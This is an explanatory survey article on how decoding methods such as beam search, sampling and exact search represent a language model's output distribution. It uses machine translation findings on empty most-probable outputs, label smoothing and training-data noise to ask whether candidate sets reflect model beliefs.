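# Do Decoding-Generated Candidate Sets Faithfully Reflect What a Language Model Believes?

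## What would it mean for a set of candidate answers to reflect a model's beliefs?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next piece of text. Multiplied together, the probabilities of the successive pieces of a reply give the probability of the complete reply. The probabilities of all complete replies to a prompt make up the model's *output distribution*. This distribution is far too large to write out, so researchers who want to know what a model takes to be true, or how sure it is, generate and study a small group of replies, called a *candidate set*.

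The procedures used to generate candidate sets can give very different impressions of the same model. Beam search looks for highly probable replies. Random sampling draws each reply with the probability the model assigns it. Minimum Bayes risk decoding takes replies produced by another procedure and picks the one that is, on average, most similar to samples from the model. These differences matter for *honesty checks*, tests that compare what a model states with an estimate of what it believes or how sure it is. If the estimate is bad, a check can flag a model that reports its uncertainty accurately, or pass one that doesn't.

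Inferring a model's beliefs from a set of candidate answers takes three steps, which papers often combine. The first is to infer the model's output distribution from the candidates. The second is to infer the *answer distribution* from the output distribution by adding up the probabilities of all replies that mean the same thing. The third is to infer belief from the answer distribution. The first two steps are statistical, but the third is partly philosophical because it depends on what a belief is and whether a language model has any.

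### Tokens and the probability of a reply

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are whole words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens, so it determines the form of the data before the model receives any, as Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) point out in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*. Many tokenizers build their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly replaces the most frequent neighbouring pair of symbols with a new symbol. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, illustrate the method with the string "abcababc". The most frequent pair is "ab", so it becomes d, and the string shrinks to "dcddc". The most frequent pair is then "dc", which becomes e, leaving "ede". The procedure gives most common words their own token if it runs for long enough on a large body of text. OpenAI's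 *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens.

A language model generates text one token at a time. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, illustrate this with the question "Who directed Fight Club?" The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program called the decoder then picks one, say "David", and appends it to the text. The model runs again on the longer text, and this time the decoder may pick "Fincher". This repeats until the decoder picks an end marker.

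The probability of the whole reply follows from the chain rule of probability. For a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, it is

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x) \times p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \dots \times p(\text{end} \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_T).$$

For example, if "David" has probability 0.9, "Fincher" after it 0.95, and the end marker after both 0.8, the reply "David Fincher" has probability 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.684. The end marker's probability is easy to forget, though *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) writes it out separately. The end marker can also come first, and the probability that it does is the probability of an empty reply.

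The product of the word probabilities shrinks quickly as a reply gets longer. In an example from Keeling and Street, fifty words with a probability of 0.8 each have a combined probability of about 0.000014. A long reply can therefore have a tiny probability even though the model gave every word a fairly high one. Software usually adds the logarithms of the probabilities to keep the numbers manageable.

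The same string can be split into tokens in many ways, and its probability is strictly the sum over all of them, though the usual practice is to score only one. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much this leaves out. In most cases the log-likelihood changed by no more than 0.5%, with larger gaps for text full of long, complex words. For short factual answers, it is reasonable to equate each reply with one token sequence.

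Scoring a single reply takes little compute, but scoring every possible reply is infeasible because the number of sequences of length $T$ is the vocabulary size raised to the power $T$. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024) note in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* that this puts the full distribution out of reach even for fairly short replies. With OpenAI's vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, there are about 3.3 × 10^26 five-token sequences, and a computer scoring a billion of them every second would need roughly ten billion years to finish.

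The problem goes away if the experimenter fixes a short list of permitted answers. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) does this with multiple-choice options and reads their exact probabilities from the model. With free replies, researchers can account for only part of the distribution. They add up the probabilities of the distinct replies in a candidate set to get its *covered mass*. Since all the probabilities sum to 1, the remainder belongs to replies outside the set, and it can be large. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) drew 1,000 random translations per sentence from several translation models. On text held out from training, the draws covered on average between 16.4% and 57.8% of the mass, depending on the language pair.

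### The Canberra example

A small invented case makes the quantities concrete. Suppose that someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and that its entire output distribution consists of eleven replies:

| Answer | Number of different replies | Probability of each reply | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra, in eight phrasings | 8 | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| Sydney | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
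| (empty reply) | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Each reply counts as one choice, as though it were a single token. That keeps the details of token-by-token search out of the arithmetic.

The *mode* of a distribution is its single most probable outcome, here "Sydney". Yet the model gives Canberra as its answer 64% of the time, more than three times as often as Sydney. Both statements are true of the same model. They come apart because eight wordings share Canberra's probability, while Sydney has all of its own in one place. (The empty reply is there because real translation systems give empty outputs some probability, and often more than any other output.)

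*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) names this pattern, in which different wordings of the same idea compete for a fixed amount of probability. When GPT-3 is asked for the most populous nation in North America and given the options "USA" and "Canada", it ranks "USA" first. If "USA" is replaced with the rarer "U.S. of A.", it ranks "Canada" first. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that this competition cannot change the model's top choice if the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. When the model above is offered "Sydney" and one phrasing of "Canberra", the gap is 0.12 and the probability outside the list is 0.72, so competition could make the wrong answer win.

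### How decoders produce candidates

*Greedy decoding* takes the most probable token at every step, so it can miss the mode, the most probable complete reply. Such a miss is called a *search error*. Suppose token A begins 60% of replies and is followed by one of three equally likely continuations, while token B begins the other 40% and always leads to the same ending. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces a reply of probability 0.2, even though the reply that starts with B has probability 0.4.

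*Beam search* makes such errors less likely. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes it as keeping several partial replies, extending each with every possible next token, scoring the results and keeping only the best few for the next round. The number kept is the beam width. With a width of two, the search in the A-and-B case would have kept B and found the mode. Beam search ends with several distinct replies, the most probable it found, and these can serve as a candidate set. In the Canberra example, where every reply is a single choice, a beam of width three returns the top three: "Sydney", "Melbourne" and one of the eight phrasings of "Canberra".

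*Ancestral sampling* draws one token at a time at random, according to the model's probabilities, until it draws the end marker. It does not search for probable replies. Welleck and colleagues explain that this is mathematically the same as drawing a complete reply from the output distribution. "Sydney" appears in about 20% of draws, and some phrasing of "Canberra" in about 64%.

Practitioners often adjust the model's probabilities before sampling. *Temperature* divides the model's raw token scores by a constant before they are converted to probabilities. A value of 1 changes nothing, lower values sharpen the distribution, and higher values flatten it. *Truncation* removes improbable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group whose combined probability exceeds a threshold p. Either adjustment may well improve the text, but both change the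 distribution the samples come from. In the Canberra example, a temperature of 0.5 squares and rescales the probabilities, so Sydney rises from 0.20 to 0.37 and Canberra falls from 0.64 to 0.48. Top-k sampling with k = 2 removes Canberra and leaves only Sydney and Melbourne.

### From candidates to the output distribution

A candidate set is *faithful* for a given statistic if the set's value matches that of the distribution it represents, within a stated error. For example, the beam of three above is faithful for the mode, which it identifies exactly, but it is useless for estimating how often the model answers "Canberra".

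Statistics has standard vocabulary for such errors. A rule that turns data into a guess at some quantity is an *estimator*. Its *bias* is the gap between the average of its guesses, over many repetitions, and the true value. Its *variance* measures how much the guesses scatter around their own average. The *mean squared error* is the average squared distance from the truth, and it combines the two:

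$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

*Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) compares the errors of ancestral sampling and beam search in estimating how far a model's alternative replies differ from the one it gave. The average over random samples is unbiased, so its error is all variance, which falls in inverse proportion to the number of samples. The beam estimate weights each reply by its probability, rescaled so that the weights sum to 1. It gives the same result every time, so it has no variance, and its error is all bias from the replies that the beam search leaves out.

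The same calculation for the probability of Canberra, whose true value is 0.64, gives:

| Candidate set | Average estimate | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 random samples | 0.64 | 0 | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| Beam of 3 | 0.20 | −0.44 | 0 | 0.194 |
| 10 random samples | 0.64 | 0 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Beam of 10 | 0.67 | +0.03 | 0 | 0.0007 |

Sampling is more accurate than beam search with three candidates, but beam search is much more accurate with ten, because by then it has found everything except the empty reply. An unbiased estimate is therefore not necessarily an accurate one. Researchers usually draw ten samples only once, and they can easily get eight Canberras or five. A beam of three gives 0.20 every time, but that repeatability doesn't show that 0.20 is right.

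### From the output distribution to the answer distribution

Suppose the first inference goes perfectly and the researcher has the full list of eleven replies. To learn what the model answers, the researcher still has to add up the replies that share a meaning. *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation* (2025) gives the standard example of "Paris is the capital of France" and "France's capital is Paris", which are different strings with the same meaning.

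We can measure the size of the correction with *entropy*, the usual measure of how spread out a distribution is. It is the average of $-\log p$ over outcomes, each weighted by its probability, and its unit is the bit when the logarithms are to base 2. A model that always gives the same reply has an entropy of zero, and one that chooses evenly among eight replies has an entropy of three bits. Researchers estimate entropy by sampling replies and averaging their negative log-probabilities, as Aichberger and colleagues describe. In the Canberra example, the entropy is 3.35 bits over the eleven replies and 1.43 bits over the four answers, so more than half of the apparent uncertainty was about phrasing. *Semantic entropy* is meant to exclude that part by measuring the entropy of the answer distribution, which researchers estimate by grouping generated replies by meaning.

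Rewording the prompt can also shift probability between answers in the same group. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, Dixon (2026) imagines a clinical model that gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. An equivalent prompt changes these to 0.20 and 0.40. The top phrase changes, but the combined probability of "urgent" is 0.60 both times.

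Once someone has decided which replies count as equivalent, all of this is addition. That decision takes judgement, and usually another model. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) uses such a model and concedes that its automatic test sometimes accepts pairs that don't quite match, so the groups might depend on the order of comparison, but it reports that this caused no noticeable trouble in practice. Short answers like "Canberra" are easy to group, but whether "Canberra, since 1913" belongs with "Canberra" is less obvious and presumably depends on what the researcher wanted to know.

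### From the answer distribution to belief

If we also accept the second inference and agree that the model answers "Canberra" with probability 0.64, does the model believe to degree 0.64 that Canberra is the capital?

Philosophers call a degree of belief in a proposition a *credence*. Keeling and Street describe the common practice of estimating a model's credences from how often it gives each answer. If a model names David Fincher as a film's director in 95 of 100 independent trials, researchers infer that it is about 95% confident that he directed it. But Keeling and Street note that a model's probabilities attach to tokens, which are bits of text, while credences attach to propositions, which are claims about the world. More sampling cannot establish that answer frequencies measure credences. That requires an argument about what makes a state a credence, and philosophers disagree about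 that even for humans.

The question is only partly philosophical, so experiments can help answer it. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treat a belief as a hidden number that each output reflects with some noise. They find that for highly capable models, a single number inferred from some of a model's responses to a case predicts its other responses to that case well. They conclude that "belief" is a useful description for these models, but leave open whether having a belief involves anything more than this predictive success.

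Dixon does not claim to identify a model's "true belief". *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reads probabilities from a model's internal activity. It presents them as estimates of how strongly the model's representations support a claim, not as direct observations of a unique set of credences.

Many papers use the word "belief" less carefully. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, study whether a model can summarise the spread of its own possible replies. They write that a summary which mentions only Paris would ignore the model's "belief in Marseille or Toulouse". Their evidence for this belief is that those names sometimes appear in samples. *From Drift to Coherence* calls the probabilities over a model's answer options its "internal belief state". Eikema and Aziz, writing about translation, recommend looking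 for frequent patterns in samples as a better guide to "the model and its beliefs". The word does little harm in translation research, because the argument there is about the output distribution and doesn't depend on calling it belief.

The meaning of "belief" matters in an honesty check. Suppose the model's stated confidence in its answer in the Canberra example is about 64%. A check that relies on a beam of three gets 0.20 and finds the model overconfident, because the first inference fails. A check that has the whole distribution but looks up only the exact string the model gave gets 0.08, because the second inference fails. A check that gets both right arrives at 0.64, and the model passes. The third inference determines whether this result shows that the model is honest about a belief or only that two of its outputs agree.

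## What did machine translation research find at the top of the distribution?

In the Canberra example, a beam of three represented the model poorly because it held only the most probable replies. Machine translation researchers found the same problem in the late 2010s, when they tried to improve translations by searching more thoroughly for probable ones. Translation suits this kind of study because test sentences come with human translations, which researchers can use to check whether the most probable output is good.

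### Wider beams and worse translations

The statistical translation systems that preceded neural ones usually improved with a wider beam, because it found more probable translations and those tended to be better. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, tried wider beams on neural systems from Edinburgh for eight language pairs. In almost every case, quality rose up to a certain width and then fell. The best width was 4 for Czech–English and about 30 for English–Romanian. Wider beams did worse mainly because they returned shorter translations. Dividing each translation's score by its length helped somewhat, but quality still dropped with very wide beams.

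*Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (Yang, Huang and Ma, 2018) gave the problem its name. In *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, Murray and Chiang (2018) tested beam widths up to 1,000. They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences an output shares with a human translation, with a penalty for outputs that are too short. Their Russian–English system scored 24.9 with a beam of 10, 22.5 with a beam of 150 and 3.7 with a beam of 1,000. At that width, its output was less than a third as long as the human translations, and 37.3% of its translations were empty.

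One of their examples shows why the empty translations appeared only with very wide beams. The correct translation begins "The British women won Olympic gold", and the end marker ranked 622nd among the possible first tokens. A beam of 10 therefore drops the empty translation at the first step, while a beam of 1,000 keeps it. The empty translation has a log-probability of −10.1, a probability of about 0.00004, which stays fixed because no more tokens are added. The correct translation loses probability with every token and is less probable than the empty one by the third step.

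Stahlberg's (2019) survey *Neural Machine Translation* gives a less extreme example, the sentence "Her husband is a former Tory councillor". The model assigned a higher probability to a German translation that left out "Tory" than to one that included it. A wide beam would drop the word, although greedy decoding kept it.

Copying the source sentence was another symptom, along with short outputs. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Auli and colleagues, 2018) found that an English–French system returned a copy of the English sentence for 2.6% of sentences with greedy decoding and 3.5% with a beam of 20.

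None of these experiments could identify the mode itself, since even a beam of 1,000 can miss it. Niehues, Cho and colleagues (2017), in *Analyzing Neural MT Search and Model Performance*, found some evidence that beam search rarely missed it. They had one system score the 50 best translations found by a stronger one. The system scored a translation from the stronger system's list above the best in its own in only 2.5% of cases, so they concluded that search errors were few. But both lists came from beam search, so the comparison couldn't reveal a translation that both searches had discarded, and a narrow beam discards empty translations early.

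### How exact search finds the mode

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, settled the matter with an algorithm that is guaranteed to find the mode. It never has to score every translation, because the probability of a partial translation can only fall as text is added:

$$p(y_1, \dots, y_j \mid x) < p(y_1, \dots, y_{j-1} \mid x).$$

Each new token multiplies the total by a number below 1. A partial translation's probability is therefore a ceiling on the probability of every complete translation that begins with it. The search uses this ceiling as follows:

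1. Run an ordinary beam search and note the probability of the translation it returns. The mode is at least as probable as any other translation, so this number is a lower bound on the mode's probability.
2. Build translations token by token, following one path as far as it goes before backing up to try the next. This is *depth-first search*. At every point, try the end marker before any other token.
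3. If a partial translation's probability falls below the bound, drop it along with everything that begins with it. This is *pruning*.
4. If a complete translation has a higher probability than the bound, record it and raise the bound to its probability.
5. When no paths remain, the best translation found so far is the mode.

Pruning never loses the mode, because everything it removes is less probable than a complete translation that the search already has.

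Suppose beam search returns a ten-word translation with a probability of 0.0001. The exact search tries the end marker first and finds that the empty translation has a probability of 0.0005, so the bound rises to 0.0005. The search can now discard any first word with a probability of 0.0003, along with every sentence that begins with it. It follows a first word with a probability of 0.4 until the running product drops below 0.0005, perhaps at the seventh word. If every other path drops below the bound before it reaches an end marker, the empty translation is the mode.

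The search tries the end marker first because raising the bound early lets it prune more and finish faster. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, later counted how many times the search has to run the model. For about half of their translation sentences, 1,000 runs were enough to find the mode and prove that it was the mode. Some sentences took around 100,000 runs, which is too slow for a translation service but manageable for a test set.

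### Empty translations at the top

Stahlberg and Byrne ran their search on all 2,169 sentences of a standard English–German news test set. The model was a Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, in its smaller "base" size. They compared the exact search with greedy decoding and with a beam of 10:

| Decoder | BLEU | Output length ÷ human length | Search errors | Empty outputs |
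|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the model's most probable output (the mode) was an empty string. Exact search, which always finds the mode, was therefore useless for translation, while beam search translated well despite missing the mode for most sentences. Widening the beam from 10 to 100 made decoding take ten times as long, and the search still missed the mode for 53.6% of sentences.

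The beam of 10 never returned an empty output, so every sentence with an empty mode counts as one of its search errors. These sentences account for 51.8 percentage points of its 57.7% search error rate. Only 5.9% of the test sentences had a non-empty mode that the beam failed to find. When the mode was not empty, the beam found it about 88% of the time. For the sentences with an empty mode, these figures don't show whether the beam found the most probable non-empty translation.

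Longer sentences were much more likely to have an empty mode, and almost all of those over 40 tokens did. The type of network mattered less than its quality. Two other designs had empty modes for 47.7% and 41.2% of sentences. The strongest system tested, a larger Transformer that the University of Cambridge had entered in a translation competition, still had them for 25.8%.

Stahlberg and colleagues repeated the experiment with four new models, covering German, Finnish and Lithuanian. Even a beam width of 500 failed to find the mode for more than 20% of the sentences in every language pair. BLEU peaked at a width of 4 and dropped sharply at larger widths.

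Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that translation systems of this kind need "just the right amount of beam search errors" to work, which they found unsatisfactory. A beam width that gives good translations does so partly because the search misses the model's most probable outputs.

### What happens if the length is fixed?

The model assigned its highest probabilities to short outputs in general, not just to the empty string. Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out the empty string by requiring each translation to be more than a quarter as long as the source sentence, and exact search then returned many translations between 0.3 and 0.5 times the source length.

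They also ran the exact search with the length fixed in advance. The most probable translation scored 37.0 BLEU, the same as the beam's, when its length was fixed to that of the beam's translation, and 37.9 when it was fixed to that of the human translation. So among translations of a sensible length, the most probable one was good, and the beam's remaining search errors made no difference to quality.

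A common remedy is *length normalisation*, which divides a translation's log-probability by its length. This raised exact search's score from 27.2 to 36.4 on the same sentences and produced translations of about the right length. The score was still slightly below the 37.0 that ordinary beam search with a beam size of 10 achieved without normalisation.

Fixing the length makes the search much slower, so the researchers dropped any sentence that took more than a day on one processor. The minimum-length run covers 73.0% of the test set and the others only 48.3%. The remaining sentences were evidently easier, since the beam of 10 scored 37.0 on them and 30.3 on the full set. The results are therefore weak evidence about long sentences, where empty modes were most common.

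Ranking a beam's candidates by length-normalised score may return better text. But a normalised score is not the probability of the reply, so the resulting list no longer approximates the most probable replies.

### What random samples look like

Exact search finds only the most probable translation. Eikema and Aziz used ancestral sampling to examine the rest of the distribution. They trained models to translate in both directions between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala. They had about 5.9 million sentence pairs for German but very little data for Nepali and Sinhala. They drew 1,000 samples for each input.

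They first compared three groups of translations of the same held-out sentences: human translations, random samples and beam search outputs. The samples were on average about as long as the human translations. The beam search outputs differed in length from the human translations in almost all cases and were usually shorter.

The comparison of words gave similar results. The researchers counted single tokens, neighbouring pairs, and ordered pairs that may have other tokens between them, then measured how well the counts from each set of translations agreed with the training data. For most of these statistics and translation directions, the human translations agreed best, followed by the samples and then the beam outputs. The samples often agreed about as well as the human translations, but sometimes noticeably less.

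Random samples give an unbiased estimate of the model's average length, so beam outputs that are shorter than the samples do not faithfully reflect the model's beliefs about length, however good the model is. Comparing the samples with human translations tests the model itself, and these models did fairly well. A model's most probable translation can be empty even when its samples have the right length on average.

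But matching the statistics doesn't make a sample a good translation. Eikema and Aziz scored single samples with METEOR, another measure of overlap with a human translation. On average, the samples scored between 0 and 14.4 points below beam search, with the largest gap for English–German news. Sets of samples did contain good translations, though. When they used the human translation to pick the best sample from a set, 5 to 10 samples were enough to beat beam search for the Nepali and Sinhala pairs, and 15 to 25 for German news.

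### How rarely the most probable outputs occur

The 1,000 samples also show how thinly these models spread their probability. The first column below is for text from the same sources as the training data, and includes the covered mass of 16.4% to 57.8% from the previous section. The other two columns are for separate test sets. The German test set was news, much like the training data, but the Nepali and Sinhala test sets came from a different domain.

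| In 1,000 samples per input | Held-out text, all directions | Test text, German pairs | Test text, Nepali and Sinhala pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average covered mass | 16.4–57.8% | 6.9–9.1% | 0.2–0.9% |
| Inputs whose beam output appeared among the samples | 54.3–92.2% | 44.3–49.3% | 4.8–8.4% |
| Inputs whose samples were all different | 3.3–37.0% | 41.5–46.7% | 52.1–87.3% |

On the hardest test sets, 1,000 samples covered less than 1% of the model's probability mass. For more than 90% of inputs, the samples never included the translation that beam search returned. Ott and colleagues had seen a similar spread in an English–French model trained on far more data (35.5 million sentence pairs), where 10,000 samples per sentence covered only 24.9% of the probability mass.

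Nobody computed the mode for these models, but the last row of the table limits how probable it is likely to be. A mode with a probability of 0.5% would appear about five times in 1,000 draws, and the chance of seeing it no more than once would be only about 4%. For most of the Nepali and Sinhala test inputs, all 1,000 samples were different, so the mode very probably has a probability below 0.5%.

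Eikema and Aziz also looked for the empty output. It appeared at least once in 1,000 draws for between 7.2% and 29.1% of the held-out inputs, depending on the direction, and for between 2.8% and 33.3% of the test inputs. For those inputs, it appeared an average of 1.2 times in 1,000 draws. This average overstates the empty output's probability because it excludes inputs for which the empty output never appeared. If the empty output were equally probable for every input, an average of 1.2 would correspond to a probability of roughly 0.0004, or one draw in 2,500.

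Together, the two studies show that even the most probable output can be very rare. The mode only has to be more probable than each other output individually, whatever their combined probability. If an empty translation with a probability of 0.0005 is the mode, the other 0.9995 must be spread over at least 2,000 translations, and nearly every sample will be one of those.

The studies tested different models, and Eikema and Aziz ran no exact search, so they could not say how often the empty output was the mode in theirs, though they thought it might well be. But the English–German models were very similar. Both were base-size Transformers trained on the 2018 data from the same annual translation competition, with the same large collection of web text left out. It therefore seems safe to combine the results for that language pair.

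Researchers disagreed about what the empty modes mean. Stahlberg and Byrne took them as evidence of a massive failure of the model to account properly for whether a translation conveys the source's meaning. Eikema and Aziz replied that searching for the mode is at least partly to blame, since the mode is a poor summary of a distribution this spread out. Both have a point. A competent translator would not leave even one sentence in 2,500 blank, so the model has learned something wrong. But the error in the distribution is tiny, and someone who draws a handful of samples will hardly ever see an empty translation. The error becomes a serious problem only when a decoder searches for the single most probable output.

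### How far the results carry over

These systems were older and much smaller than today's language models, and most of them were trained from scratch only to translate. The four models that Stahlberg and colleagues tested had 121 million parameters each. Even then, the problem did not affect every task. The same researchers trained a model of the same design to correct grammatical errors and found no search errors with beams wider than 10. On average, that model's most probable output held 40% of the probability.

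Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026) note in *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* that the best translation systems are now general language models that researchers prompt or adapt for translation. Because of the earlier findings, they tested beams only up to a width of 7, so their results don't show whether very wide beams still do harm. In NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model, about half of 124 target languages benefited from the widest of these beams. In *Salute the Classic*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 models to translate German and concluded that the beam search problem may not apply to large language models.

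Wider beams can also fail to help outside translation. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) tested three 7-billion-parameter language models on reasoning questions. When the models' own token probabilities guided the search, no beam width they tried improved on a width of 1. They attribute this to noisy scoring rather than empty outputs. The probabilities are an imperfect guide to which line of reasoning is correct, and the more candidates a search compares, the more likely it is to pick one whose score is too high by chance.

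## Why can a good model have an empty or odd most probable output?

Researchers have explained the empty translations in three ways. One is that the model is faulty, for example because training has biased it towards short outputs. Another is that the mode is simply a poor summary of a distribution spread over a vast number of outputs. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, add a third: a little repetitive noise in the training data gives even a perfectly fitted model a bad mode. ("MAP" is short for *maximum a posteriori* decoding, the technical name for searching for the mode.)

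All three explanations can be true at once, but they have different implications for candidate sets. If the model is badly fitted, an empty mode is a reason to distrust its samples too, but the samples may be fine if only the other two explanations hold.

### Faults in the model

If faulty training causes empty modes, then changing the training should change how common they are. Yan, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Digging Errors in NMT*, tested this by running exact search on several variants of an English–German Transformer:

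| Variant | Empty modes | BLEU with beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64.7% | 27.2 |
| No label smoothing | 34.9% | 26.8 |
| Extra data with machine-translated English | 27.3% | 27.4 |
| Extra data with machine-translated German | 0.9% | 28.1 |
| Three times as many encoder layers | 53.6% | 28.0 |
| Layers twice as wide | 44.7% | 28.5 |

*Label smoothing* is a common training technique that keeps a model from becoming overconfident. The model learns to give the correct next token a probability of about 0.9 instead of 1, and to spread the other 0.1 evenly over the vocabulary. The vocabulary includes the end marker, so with 32,000 tokens the model learns to give a probability of about 0.000003 to stopping immediately. No translation of $T$ tokens can have a probability much above $0.9^T$, which falls below 0.000003 at about 120 tokens. Beyond that length, the empty translation would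 be the most probable output even for a sentence with only one correct translation. Ordinary sentences are much shorter, but smoothing still makes a 30-token translation about 24 times less probable.

Label smoothing is therefore a fault in this sense, because it makes the model's distribution differ from the data's. But even without it, about a third of the modes were still empty.

The extra machine-translated German almost eliminated empty modes. Yan and colleagues suspect it made the model more confident. Machine translations also tend to be more uniform than human ones, so the model presumably learned fewer ways to translate each sentence and gave each a higher probability. If so, the drop in empty modes is as much evidence of a narrower distribution as of a corrected fault.

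An empty mode is also a poor measure of a model's overall quality. Yan and colleagues found that the standard model's probabilities ranked its ten most probable translations by quality little better than chance. Across 200 random samples, the ranking was clearly better than chance.

The clearest fault is in a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters, which Yoshida and colleagues trained to write the last sentence of a five-sentence story. The most probable output was empty for 28.7% of 1,571 stories, and the empty output had an average probability of 4 or 5 in 10,000. Because the stories were much cleaner than typical translation data, the researchers attribute the empty outputs to model error, probably left over from GPT-2's original training.

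Further training can also make a model's probabilities better match the quality of its outputs. *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* (2025) did this with a 7-billion-parameter translation model. Before this training, beam search with a beam of 5 did worse than drawing 10 samples and keeping the best. Afterwards, it did about as well as keeping the best of 100. This improvement doesn't show that the original model fitted its data badly, because a model can match its data perfectly and still give bad outputs a high probability.

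### Is the mode just unrepresentative?

Eikema and Aziz argued that the mode of a translation model holds so little probability that it is close to arbitrary. The most probable outcome can be unlike almost everything that happens. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. In 100 flips, the most probable sequence is 100 heads, with a probability of about 3 × 10^-16. A particular sequence with 70 heads and 30 tails is about a hundred billion times less probable. But there are about 3 × 10^25 such sequences, so nearly every run of 100 flips has roughly 70 heads. Information theorists call these outcomes the *typical set*. Welleck and colleagues cite an analysis that found that the outputs of mode-seeking decoders often fall outside it.

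This explains why the mode is rare and untypical, but not why it is bad. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) treats these as separate points, and an example from Yoshida's doctoral thesis, *Making the Most of your Model* (2023), shows why. In the example, each position in a four-word sentence holds either a common word, with a probability of 10%, or one of 90 rare words, with a probability of 1% each. About 66% of sentences contain only rare words, while the mode has the common word in every position and a probability of 1 in 10,000. The mode is bland, which is a drawback in a novel but possibly an advantage in a technical manual.

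If being rare made a mode bad, then other very improbable modes should also be bad. Yoshida and colleagues tested this on a Chinese–English translation model by searching for the most probable translation of each fixed length. One of their inputs was a headline about a bombing in a Thai tourist area:

| Length in tokens | Probability, per million | Most probable translation |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 367 | (empty) |
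| 4 | 99 | Four people died |
| 6 | 57 | Four people were killed. |
| 8 | 31 | In Thailand, four people died. |
| 10 | 24 | A bomb blast in Thailand killed four people. |
| 12 | 68 | The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people. |

All of these translations are fluent, yet less probable than the empty one. The researchers also randomly picked ten longer sentences from those with an empty mode. For eight of them, the most probable 12-token translation was grammatical, even though the human translations had 25 to 35 tokens. For the story model, all 30 randomly selected fixed-length modes were grammatical and relevant.

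Exact search was too slow for lengths above 12 tokens, so these results are weak evidence about long outputs. They are consistent with Stahlberg and Byrne's good scores for translations of a fixed, realistic length. A widely spread distribution can have a good mode, so something other than spread must make the empty output the most probable.

### A little noise in the training data

Yoshida and colleagues' explanation supplies that missing cause. Suppose an input has $N$ equally good outputs, and noise replaces a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training examples with one of $M$ bad outputs, chosen at random. A model that fits this data perfectly gives each good output a probability of $(1-\varepsilon)/N$ and each bad one a probability of $\varepsilon/M$. The bad outputs are more probable when

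$$\frac{\varepsilon}{M} > \frac{1-\varepsilon}{N}, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \varepsilon > \frac{M}{M+N}.$$

If a simple sentence has 20 good translations and 10 bad outputs, the threshold is 10/30, so the noise has to affect more than a third of the examples before a bad output becomes the mode. Now suppose there are 2^100 equally good ways to write the abstract of a scientific paper, the number that 100 yes-or-no choices would produce. With the same 10 bad outputs, the threshold drops to 7.9 × 10^-30.

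If one training example in a trillion were noise, each bad abstract would be about 10^17 times as probable as any particular good one. Still, only one in a trillion samples from the model would be a bad abstract. This is also how "Sydney" came first in the Canberra example.

Noise has this effect only if it is repetitive. An empty output, a copy of the input and a stock phrase each take only one form, so the probability of each goes to a single string.

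Real training data contains plenty of such noise. Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings, is a standard source for training translation systems. Yoshida found that about 0.39% of its 1.9 million German–English pairs have German text but an empty English side. That is about 1 in 256, or 1 in 2^8. A sentence with more than eight independent two-way choices of wording has more than 256 translations, and they cannot all be as probable as the empty one.

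Engineers can delete pairs with empty translations, but Yoshida points out that partly cut-off translations are harder to find. One German line in Europarl, which means roughly "And the lyrics continue:", has only "And" as its English translation. A model trained on such pairs learns that a translation can stop after one word, and might well generalise to stopping before the first. Yoshida accepts that this would count as model error if the data contained no empty translations, but describes it as a wrong generalisation from noisy data. It is therefore not always clear whether the model or the data is at fault.

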